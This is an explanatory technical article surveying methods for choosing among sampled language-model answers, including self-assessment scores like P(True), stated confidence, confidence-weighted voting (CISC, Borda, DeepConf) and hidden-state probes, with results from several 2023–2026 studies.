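Fang and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much repeated samples are worth. Samples from one model tend to be right or wrong together, because the model knows some answers and not others. If K models each produce M samples, and ρ is the correlation between errors from the same model, the samples are worth about as much as

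KM / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With one model and a correlation of 0.5, five samples are worth 1.7 independent ones and 20 are worth 1.9. No number of samples would be worth more than two. Four models with four samples each are worth 6.4.

The difference matters most for guarantees. Fang and colleagues consider four models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with four samples per model, and calculate the chance that at least 70% of the samples are wrong. That chance is about 1 in 100 million if all the samples are independent, but about 1 in 10,000 if the correlation within each model is 0.5. Even the second figure depends on different models making their mistakes independently, which is optimistic if they learned the same misconception from similar training data.

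## Self-assessment and votes weighted by certainty

If a model repeats the same mistake in most of its samples, an agreement score will favour the mistake. A program can instead ask the model to assess each candidate, then return the one with the best assessment. It can also combine the two approaches by giving candidates with higher certainty scores more weight in a vote.

### Asking a model to assess its answers

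Researchers mostly use three kinds of request:

- **True or false.** The program shows the model a question and one candidate, and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together. If those tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This score is known as P(True).
- **Multiple choice.** The program lists the candidates as A, B, C and so on, and asks for the letter of the best one. Each candidate's score is the log-probability of its letter.
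- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a number, such as 85 out of 100, or picks a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

P(True) and multiple choice need token probabilities, while stated confidence needs only text and so works with any chatbot.

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) turns the first two requests into methods for choosing among sampled answers. In Sample and Eval, the model answers the true-or-false question about each candidate separately. In Sample and Select, the model is given a list of all the candidates and chooses one by its letter.

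Ren and colleagues describe three problems with scoring candidates by their letters. The model may assign more probability to a position in the list, regardless of the answer there. Two correct candidates split the probability, so each looks doubtful. And if every candidate is wrong, the model still has to pick one, perhaps with high probability.

To deal with the last problem, they added the option "None of the above". The program never returns this option, but uses its probability as a warning that the chosen answer may be wrong. They also proposed a hybrid that chooses an answer by its letter and then scores that answer with the true-or-false question. When the hybrid includes "None of the above", the program subtracts that option's probability from the score.

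*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) gives an example with GPT-4.1. Asked which US state produces the most peaches, the model answered California in three of four samples and Georgia, a common misconception, in the other. The true-or-false scores were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 for the California answers and 0.42 for Georgia. In the multiple-choice version, the first California answer got about 90% of the probability although two other options were also California, possibly because of a bias toward the first position. "None of the above" got about 0.1%.

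### Results for each design

Ren and colleagues sampled four answers to each question in TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and used a trained classifier to grade them. Accuracy is the percentage of chosen answers that were truthful, and the AUROC compares chosen answers to different questions:

| Score | PaLM 2-L accuracy | PaLM 2-L AUROC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
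| Total log-probability | 48.2 | 0.40 | 67.2 | 0.41 |
| Mean log-probability | 52.8 | 0.50 | 67.2 | 0.42 |
| Sample and Select | 58.3 | 0.53 | 72.2 | 0.48 |
| Sample and Select, with "none" | 58.1 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Sample and Eval | 59.1 | 0.74 | 67.8 | 0.48 |
| Sample and Eval, other candidates shown | 59.0 | 0.69 | 68.5 | 0.51 |
| Hybrid | 58.3 | 0.74 | 72.2 | 0.52 |
| Hybrid, with "none" | 58.1 | 0.75 | – | – |

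With PaLM 2-L, every self-assessment design beat mean log-probability at choosing answers by 5 to 6 percentage points. The designs differed by at most one point, too little to rank them, but their AUROCs varied much more. Sample and Select's letter probability barely distinguished right chosen answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. Adding a "None of the above" option raised it to 0.73.

The GPT-3 results are less encouraging. Sample and Select improved accuracy by 5 points, but no design had an AUROC much above 0.5. Ren and colleagues don't give the accuracy of a random candidate. On questions that invite misconceptions, the most probable answer may be worse than a random one, which would make self-assessment look better by comparison.

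Ren and colleagues averaged the letter scores over every possible order of the candidates to remove the effect of position, but this raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy only from 58.3% to 58.9%. Having the model criticise and rewrite every candidate before scoring added 6 to 7 points to most of the scores, including the log-probabilities.

Self-assessment helped less with summaries of Reddit posts. Selecting by mean log-probability gave a good summary 69.4% of the time, and the self-assessment designs did so 68.7% to 70.8% of the time, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.55. The prompts asked for concise and comprehensive summaries, so this test doesn't measure faithfulness.

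Kapikiran and colleagues repeated the designs with five newer models, from Ministral-3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, to GPT-4.1. They used TruthfulQA, the academic questions in MMLU, and medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA, and another language model graded the answers. Averaging their results over the three sets of questions gives:

| Score | Five models, accuracy | Five models, AUROC | GPT-4.1, accuracy | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Ministral-3-3B, accuracy | Ministral-3-3B, AUROC |
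|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), one greedy answer | 44.0 | 0.63 | 54.3 | 0.66 | 30.5 | 0.63 |
| Total log-probability | 45.4 | 0.60 | 59.8 | 0.56 | 30.2 | 0.60 |
| Mean log-probability | 45.3 | 0.64 | 59.8 | 0.60 | 29.4 | 0.63 |
| Sample and Select | 47.1 | 0.53 | 61.0 | 0.53 | 31.0 | 0.55 |
| Sample and Select, with "none" | 46.5 | 0.60 | 60.4 | 0.59 | 30.1 | 0.66 |
| Sample and Eval | 46.8 | 0.64 | 60.2 | 0.60 | 31.7 | 0.65 |
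| Sample and Eval, other candidates shown | 46.8 | 0.64 | 60.1 | 0.59 | 32.4 | 0.66 |
| Hybrid | 47.1 | 0.64 | 61.0 | 0.62 | 31.0 | 0.63 |
| Hybrid, with "none" | 46.5 | 0.66 | 60.4 | 0.64 | 30.1 | 0.67 |

Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can assess their own answers about as reliably as large ones. The AUROCs support this, since Ministral-3-3B matched GPT-4.1 despite getting only half as many answers right. Adding "None of the above" raised the AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons across the five models, though it slightly lowered accuracy.

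Self-assessment improved very little on mean log-probability, which takes almost no extra computation. Sample and Select chose a correct answer 1.8 points more often on average than mean log-probability did, and most designs had about the same AUROC as mean log-probability. For GPT-OSS-120B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51 on all three sets, no better than guessing, while mean log-probability reached 0.65 to 0.74.

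GPT-4.1's single greedy answer was right on 65.0% of TruthfulQA questions, while the most probable of four samples was right on 71.9%. The greedy score looks suspiciously low, because the two answers should usually be much alike. The gap may come from a difference in how the researchers ran the two tests.

The wording of the question could also matter. Both groups asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". A true answer might score badly on this question if it is vague or touches on a dangerous subject, so asking only about truth might reduce hallucination more.

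### What stated confidence tracks

Stated confidence is often too high. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested Qwen3-14B on four sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA, where the model got 73% right, its stated confidence differed from the actual rate of correct answers by 18 percentage points on average. On SimpleQA-Verified, where it got 7% right, the difference was 66 points.

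Stated confidence can rank answers even when the percentages are unrealistic. Qwen's still had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83 on the three easier sets, though this measures how well it separates correct from incorrect answers across different questions, not how well it ranks answers to the same question. A model that gives nearly every answer the same number provides little basis for ranking candidates. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, stated a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time on one test of difficult multiple-choice questions.

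That result comes from Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, a second prompt showed it the answer and asked it to choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran then calculated how well the earlier rating predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it.

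Stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating scale. Four of the eight models reason at length before answering, and the gap was about as large for them as for the others. The probability of the answer's letter showed no such gap. In the four models without long reasoning, it also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

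The gap between how well stated confidence predicts the decision to answer and how well it predicts correctness doesn't alone prove that stated confidence contains something unrelated to truth. Suppose a model states its estimated chance of being right and declines to answer whenever that estimate is below 60%. The stated number would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly.

Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that letter probabilities could predict, then tested whether the remainder predicted anything. If stated confidence were only a noisy version of the estimate that letter probabilities give, the remainder should predict nothing. It still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. This is good evidence that stated confidence has a separate component, provided that letter probabilities capture most of the model's information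 about whether its answer is right. That assumption is plausible for a model that answers immediately with one letter, but less so for reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than letter probability in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also found that a simple classifier could predict from Gemma 4's internal activations whether the model would commit, with an AUROC of 0.94. The classifier used activations from immediately after the model had answered, before it saw the second prompt. A similar classifier for correctness reached only 0.66.

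Stated confidence contains some information about truth, as Kumaran stresses. But a program that returns the candidate with the highest stated confidence is partly choosing the answer the model is most likely to commit to, which may be wrong.

### The CISC rule

A weighted vote uses certainty scores without relying on a single top score. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call their version confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC). If sample i has final answer aᵢ and certainty score cᵢ, its weight is

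wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

and the program returns the answer whose samples have the greatest total weight. The temperature T here has nothing to do with the sampling temperature. It controls how much the scores matter compared with the number of votes.

Suppose a model answers the Sydney Harbour Bridge question six times. Three samples answer 1930, each with a score of 0.5. Two answer 1932, which is correct, with scores of 0.8, and one answers 1923, with 0.9. Each answer's share of the total weight is then:

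| Answer | Plain vote | T = 1 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 1932 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 1923 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

As T grows, the weights become equal and CISC becomes a plain majority vote, which returns 1930. As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring answer gets all the weight and CISC becomes CRR, which returns 1923. In this example, only the intermediate temperature returns the correct year, but with other scores either extreme could be right.

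Developers need answers already marked right or wrong to choose T, and the right value depends on the scale of the scores. At T = 1, an answer with a stated confidence of 90 out of 100 gets about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of one with 80. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that, with this setting and ten samples, accuracy was 1.4% lower than with a plain vote. When they tuned T on a tenth of the questions, accuracy was 0.4% higher than with a plain vote.

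### How many samples CISC saves

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested CISC with nine open-weight models of 2 to 123 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH), a set of reasoning puzzles, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers also tested two simpler rules, one that returns the candidate with the highest P(True) and one that uses P(True) only to break ties. The table shows how many samples a plain vote needed to match each rule's accuracy, and how much each rule changed accuracy compared with a plain vote on the same number of samples. The changes are relative, so a rise from 50% to 51% counts as 2%.

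| Rule | Plain-vote samples to match 5 | Plain-vote samples to match 10 | Accuracy change with 5 | Accuracy change with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISC, stated confidence of 0 or 1 | 6.1 | 11.1 | +0.4% | +0.2% |
| CISC, stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 6.4 | 14.4 | +0.8% | +0.4% |
| CISC, mean log-probability | 6.5 | 14.6 | +1.1% | +0.8% |
| CISC, P(True) | 8.4 | 18.6 | +1.6% | +1.1% |
| P(True) only to break ties | 6.8 | 13.9 | +1.3% | +0.7% |
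| Highest P(True) alone | 4.5 | 5.4 | −1.9% | −4.5% |

Ten votes weighted by P(True) did as well as about 19 plain ones, which is 46% fewer samples. The self-assessment adds only about 20 input tokens and one output token to an answer that typically runs to hundreds. The accuracy gains are much smaller than the reduction in samples suggests, because plain voting improves so slowly after the first few samples that matching even a small gain takes many more samples.

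Breaking ties accounts for most of the gain with five samples and over half with ten. Anyone who already uses a majority vote could get that part of the gain without choosing a temperature.

CRR, which returns the candidate with the highest P(True), did worse than a plain vote. With ten candidates, it was only about as accurate as a plain vote among five. Adding candidates makes the vote more stable, but it also gives the model more chances to rate a wrong answer highly.

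Two doctoral students looked for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses to MMLU-Pro, without seeing the P(True) scores, to check what the scores might reflect. They found such signs in 67% of responses with relatively low scores and 33% of those with high ones. Typical problems were unfinished calculations and solutions that matched none of the options. Factual mistakes often show no such signs, so P(True) may work less well on them.

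A small experiment suggests that weighting votes by stated confidence can also work with a commercial model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) used 16 samples from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 for "Very confident", "Moderately confident" and "Uncertain" did better than a plain vote, and scores from 0 to 10 did better still.

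### Borda voting

Scores can be on awkward scales, so Kang and colleagues replace them with ranks. They order the N candidates by self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token predictions are from uniform. The candidate in position r then gets

(N − r + 1)ᵖ votes

The method resembles the Borda count, an election system in which higher-ranked candidates get more points. With five candidates and p = 1, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the top two agree on one answer and the other three on another, the top two win by 9 to 6, although they would lose a plain vote. At p = 0, every candidate gets one vote. As p grows, the top candidate eventually outweighs all the others together. Raising p therefore works much like lowering the temperature in CISC.

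Used alone, self-certainty did worse than a majority vote in Kang and colleagues' tests, so they tried several ways of combining the two. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Rule | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-certainty alone | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| Highest average self-certainty per answer | 46.9 | 32.9 |
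| Highest total self-certainty per answer | 59.1 | 63.5 |
| Borda voting, p = 0.5 | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

Averaging by answer does badly because it ignores how many samples gave each answer. An answer that appears once with an unusually high score beats one that appears 40 times with ordinary scores. A larger sample contains more of these one-off answers, so accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.9%.

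Adding up the scores avoids this, but the result barely differs from a plain vote. In Kang and colleagues' quadratic equation example, the correct solution would count for only 17% more than the wrong one. Using ranks instead of scores exaggerates such differences.

Even so, Borda voting beat the majority vote by only 0.7 points with 64 samples. Across four tests of maths and code, Borda voting at p = 1.2 averaged 56.5% and the majority vote averaged 56.1%. Too large a p can reduce accuracy, which fell to 60.0% on MATH with 64 samples at p = 2. Kang and colleagues suggest p = 0.3 for up to 16 samples and p = 1.2 for 32 or more, but they derived these values from the same tests, so the values may not suit other tasks.

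### Filtering before the vote

DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, can discard low-scoring solutions before holding a weighted vote. They sampled 512 solutions per problem and kept either the top 90% or the top 10%. The table shows accuracy on two 2025 maths competitions, AIME and HMMT. The filters score each solution by the model's certainty over its last 2,048 tokens. The last row averages all 14 combinations of model and test in their main comparison.

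| Model and test | Majority vote | Weighted, no filter | Top 90%, weighted | Top 10%, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 82.3 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Average of 14 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

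Weighting alone changed almost nothing, probably because the scores were too similar, as Kang and colleagues' totals were. Almost all the improvement came from discarding 90% of the solutions, which works like a very steep weighting. That steepness also makes the strict filter risky. It lowered accuracy in three of the 14 combinations, and Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models being highly certain of wrong solutions. Each competition has only 30 problems, so GPT-OSS-120B's drop on HMMT equals about one problem and DeepSeek-8B's gain about four.

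A strict filter also needs a large sample. Keeping a tenth of 512 solutions leaves about 51 votes, but a tenth of ten is a single vote, which makes the method the same as CRR. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* used 128 solutions per question and found that the 10% filter left too few votes, while DeepConf's weights without a filter hardly changed the result.

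Later methods are designed to improve the weights. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports 32 questions on which its weighted vote and a majority vote gave different results. The weighted vote was right on 29 of them and the majority vote on three. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), two training methods produced models with nearly the same accuracy on single answers, but weighted voting consistently helped one model more because its certainty followed correctness more closely.

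### When a perfect ranking loses the vote

A weighted vote can return a wrong answer even if the scores rank the candidates perfectly. Suppose the correct answer is 1932, and one of five candidates has that answer and a weight of 2, while the other four have the answer 1930 and a weight of 1 each. CRR would return 1932 because that candidate has the highest score, but the vote would return 1930 by 4 to 2.

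If the four wrong candidates had given four different years, 1932 would have won by 2 to 1. The worst case for a vote is therefore one repeated mistake. If a share q of the candidates is right, all the wrong ones agree, and each right candidate has r times the weight of a wrong one, the right answer wins only if

q × r > 1 − q, or equivalently q > 1 / (1 + r)

With r = 2, more than a third of the candidates have to be right for the weighted vote to succeed. Taubenfeld and colleagues also use r = 2 to show how much weights can help. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a plain vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, while the weighted vote needs fewer than ten. But when only one candidate in five is right, r has to be greater than 4.

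Steeper weights would let the right answer win when only the highest-scored candidate gives it. In Borda voting with five candidates, the top one loses to the other four combined by 25 to 30 at p = 2 but wins by 125 to 100 at p = 3. However, p = 3 would also let a wrong candidate with the highest score outvote four right ones. Whether steep weights help overall depends on which situation is more common. The results for CISC and Borda voting suggest that, with current scores, a lone top candidate is more often wrong than the majority it would outvote.

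*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) tries to improve the weights by having the model redo the later part of its reasoning and giving more weight to answers that keep coming back. The paper proves that, with two possible answers and enough samples, this can recover a right answer that a plain vote would miss, provided the right answer appears often enough and comes back more reliably than the wrong one. The method can also return an answer that was missing from the original samples.

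Most of these experiments used maths and reasoning problems, but Xi and colleagues also tested factual recall. With 16 samples per TriviaQA question, a majority vote was right 78.6% of the time, the most confident sample 77.8% and a confidence-weighted vote 79.1%. At least one sample was right for 87.2% of the questions, so weighting the votes recovered only about a twentieth of the correct answers that the model had produced but the majority vote had missed.

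## Comparing answers to the same question

CRR compares answers to the same question, but most published tests of certainty scores pool answers to different questions. A score can do well on those tests and still be useless for choosing between candidate answers to one question.

### An AUROC of 0.9 that doesn't help

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each:

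| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The 20 answers make 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 81 pairs and lower in one, and the other 18 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.9. But all the answers to the same question have the same score, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5, and using the score to choose among a question's answers is the same as picking at random. The chosen answer is right 90% of the time for the first question and 10% of the time for the second, although both questions have a right answer among their candidates.

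Even well-calibrated scores can fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, as Taubenfeld and colleagues show with a similar example. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, they would match the rates of right answers perfectly, but all answers to a given question would still have the same score. Semantic entropy also gives every answer to a question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is always 0.5.

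Zhou and colleagues define a measure for each ability. For one question, let S⁺ be the score of a randomly chosen right answer and S⁻ the score of a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

within-question AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

They average this over the questions that have both right and wrong answers, since the others offer nothing to compare.

To compare questions, they use each question's mean score, M, and its share of right answers. For a randomly chosen pair of questions, let M₁ be the mean score of the one the model gets right more often and M₂ that of the other. Then

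cross-question C-index = P(M₁ > M₂) + ½ P(M₁ = M₂)

The C-index is 1 in the example because the question with more right answers has the higher mean score. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

### Five models on maths and science

Zhou and colleagues sampled 512 responses to each question from five open-weight reasoning models. They used 60 AIME competition problems and the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond, so the experiment measures whether the final answer is correct, not whether the model invented facts.

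The comparison covered four scores, each averaged over the tokens of a response. Self-certainty and negative entropy were calculated from only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Maximum log-probability is the log-probability of the most probable token, whether or not that token was sampled. The logit gap is the difference between the log-probabilities of the most probable and twentieth most probable tokens.

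Certainty was better at comparing questions than at comparing answers for every model and every score. The table gives the results for the logit gap. It also shows the percentage of correct answers from a majority vote among 256 responses, and from a vote that gives responses with a larger logit gap more weight:

| Model | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
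|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 79.6 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 78.7 | 79.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B's certainty was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question, and weighting its votes by certainty didn't help. The three models with a within-question AUROC above 0.64 gained 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points from weighting.

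Pooling responses across questions almost completely hides the score's weakness at comparing answers to the same question. For the logit gap, the right response scored higher than the wrong one in 80.1% of pairs from different questions but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The second figure is below the average of 0.615 because questions with a more even mix of right and wrong responses contribute more pairs. About 99% of all pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799. It would still have been 0.798 if the score had been no better than chance within questions.

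Part of certainty's advantage in comparing different questions comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. When Zhou and colleagues left these out, the average C-index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666. That is still above the 0.615 for answers to the same question, but the difference could be due to chance, and the order reversed for Gemma 4-26B. It is therefore unclear whether certainty compares questions better than answers when a model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For CRR, how well certainty ranks answers to the same question matters more than this comparison, and 0.615 is low.

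### What else raises the score

Certainty also depends on the kind of text. The average logit gap was 14.6 for tokens containing ordinary words, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for digits. A response with more formulas can therefore have a higher average gap without being more likely to be correct.

Similarly, in words that take two tokens, the average logit gap was 15.1 for the first token and 21.4 for the second, presumably because the start of a word leaves few ways to finish it.

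Removing these effects helped only a little. Scoring just the first token of each word or number raised the within-question AUROC by at most 0.003 on average, and leaving out digits raised it by at most 0.008. Giving ordinary words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight raised it for four of the five models, by at most about 0.02.

The position of the tokens matters more, at least for the two weaker scores. These are the averages over all models and tests:

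| Score | Within-question AUROC, whole response | Within-question AUROC, last 1,000 tokens | C-index, whole response | C-index, first 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.626 | 0.740 | 0.723 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.626 | 0.733 | 0.717 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.589 | 0.664 | 0.708 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.585 | 0.659 | 0.709 |

The first 1,000 tokens of a response already indicate how hard the question is for the model, but their logit gap has a within-question AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, probably because most mistakes come later. The logit gap had its highest AUROC, 0.651, over the last 5% of a response. Removing the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens left the AUROC almost unchanged, so the answer itself doesn't explain the better results near the end.

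P-CRR uses the mean log-probability of the sampled tokens, which none of the four scores matches exactly. Maximum log-probability is the closest, and over whole responses it was barely better than guessing.

### One top pick or a vote

Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of using self-certainty to choose an answer from the same 256 responses. The percentages of correct answers, averaged over the five models, were:

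| Test | Top response | Majority vote | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.94 | 83.41 | 85.78 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.53 | 81.40 | 81.58 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 69.07 | 71.32 | 71.53 |
| Average | 73.85 | 78.71 | 79.63 |

Returning the response with the highest certainty score, as CRR does, was almost 5 points worse than an unweighted vote. Weighting the votes by the same scores, however, did slightly better than the unweighted vote. A weak score can help when its errors average out over many responses, which can't happen when the score is used to pick a single one.

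The comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen response, so it can't show whether the top pick was better than a random one. *SCATR* (2026) includes one and found that choosing by token-level certainty gave results similar to random selection and far below pass@N. This held whether the score covered the whole response, its last 2,048 tokens or its least certain passages.

Zhou and colleagues propose using the beginning and end of a response for the task each suits best. Their program samples until 32 responses have a large enough logit gap in their first 1,000 tokens, or until it reaches 256 responses. It then weights each vote by the logit gap over its response's last 500 tokens. This method answered 79.54% of questions correctly with 17.6% of the tokens that 256 full responses would need.

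Most of that saving is possible because sampling more than a few dozen responses helps little. A plain vote among 32 responses to every question got 78.27% right with 12.5% of the tokens. Using certainty to decide how many responses to sample raised the plain vote's accuracy only to 78.44%, and most of the remaining gain came from weighting the votes.

### A probe of hidden states on factual questions

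The most direct recent test of factual accuracy comes from Xi and colleagues, who measured certainty with a probe. At each token, every layer of a model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. It has 5,120 numbers in Qwen3-14B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns this list, h, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on about 10,000 TriviaQA responses, each labelled right or wrong. The probe's input is the model's hidden state after it has finished reasoning and just before it gives its answer. Using the probe requires access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't use it with a commercial chatbot.

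They then tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with ten responses per question and no source text. Calibration error is the average difference between the score and the actual rate of right answers, in percentage points:

| Test | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Pooled AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.8 | 1.5 | 0.948 | 0.743 |
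| EntityQuestions | 52.9 | 1.4 | 0.913 | 0.700 |
| NQ-open | 43.6 | 7.8 | 0.826 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 66.1 | 7.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 |

The probe was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, even on the three sets it wasn't trained on. Its pooled AUROC was also excellent on TriviaQA and EntityQuestions. But it was much weaker at ranking answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.650 over all four sets. Counting how many of the ten responses gave the same answer reached 0.637, and stated confidence reached 0.596. For the other model, Ministral-3-8B, counting did better than the probe, at 0.669 against 0.637.

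A better estimate can still make a wrong answer look likely. When asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990, Qwen answered York and stated a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York 66%, which is lower but still well above half.

Xi and colleagues also trained models to state the probe's score as their confidence. In one version, they replaced each training response's score with the average for all 20 responses to the same question. Averaging removes any information about which response is right, yet it made the models better calibrated, so the score differences between responses to the same question were evidently not useful for training. On the three sets not used for training, the calibration error fell from 11.3 to 9.9 points for Qwen and from 14.0 to 8.9 for Ministral.

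Earlier research had made hidden states look more promising, partly because the tests were easier. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which a probe classified statements as true or false. The probe was right about 83% of the time using a middle layer of Llama 2-7B. But many of the false statements were ones a model would be unlikely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

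Servedio and colleagues built harder tests from falsehoods that were plausible to the model and from its own answers to questions. They concluded that the earlier findings held only in part, and that applying them to text the model had generated "remains challenging". CRR always involves this harder case, because the model generates every candidate.

### The gap between selection and pass@N

Xi and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question to see how much of the available gain the probe could capture. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of correct answers were:

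| Test | Single response | Top probe score | Majority vote | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 31.5 | 30.6 | 44.7 |
| NQ-open | 44.0 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 69.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 24.6 |

The single-response figures come from the runs with ten responses. Choosing the response with the top probe score achieved about a third of the possible gain over these figures on TriviaQA, a quarter on EntityQuestions, and less than a tenth on the other two sets. Overall, it did about as well as a majority vote, although, unlike the vote, it needed labelled training data. The pattern was the same for Ministral, with the majority vote slightly ahead on three of the four sets.

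A better score could not close all of this gap, because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model picks a year at random from 20 plausible ones, 32 attempts have an 81% chance of including the right one. Pass@32 then counts the question as solved, even though the model has no information that favors the right year over the others. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the difference between 7.4% and 24.6% on SimpleQA-Verified. The gap on TriviaQA is more likely to include facts that the model knows but doesn't reliably recall.

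Different certainty scores sometimes correct different majority-vote errors, so a program might do better by choosing a score for each question. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) tested this in a pilot with 100 questions and five certainty scores. The best single score got three more questions right than a majority vote. Two automatic rules for choosing a score got three and two more than the vote, while a perfect choice would have got six more. The sample is too small to rank the rules, but neither did better than the best single score.

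### Calibration is a poor guide to usefulness

Taubenfeld and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that the usual tests didn't predict which scores would help in a vote. They therefore took all pairs of a right and a wrong response to the same question and measured how often the right one had the higher score. They call this within-question discrimination. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' average, it gives more weight to questions with many such pairs.

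The table compares it with calibration error, in percentage points after rescaling the scores, and with the share of samples that each score saved in a weighted vote (CISC) with ten responses:

| Score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 4.6 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Mean log-probability | 9.0 | 59.0% | 31% |
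| P(True) | 3.0 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful, but ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination matched their order of usefulness. With four scores, such a match would happen by chance only once in 24 times, though a test with more scores would be more convincing.

P(True) also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones steadily better as the difference between two scores grew, at least for Gemma2-9B on maths problems. A program could therefore overrule the majority only when one candidate scores much higher than the others.

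P(True) doesn't work for every model. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* computed it for 192,512 answers that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, gave to MMLU-Pro questions, and found an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The paper suggests that sampling at a high temperature produced wrong answers that sounded confident, and that the same model then rated them highly.

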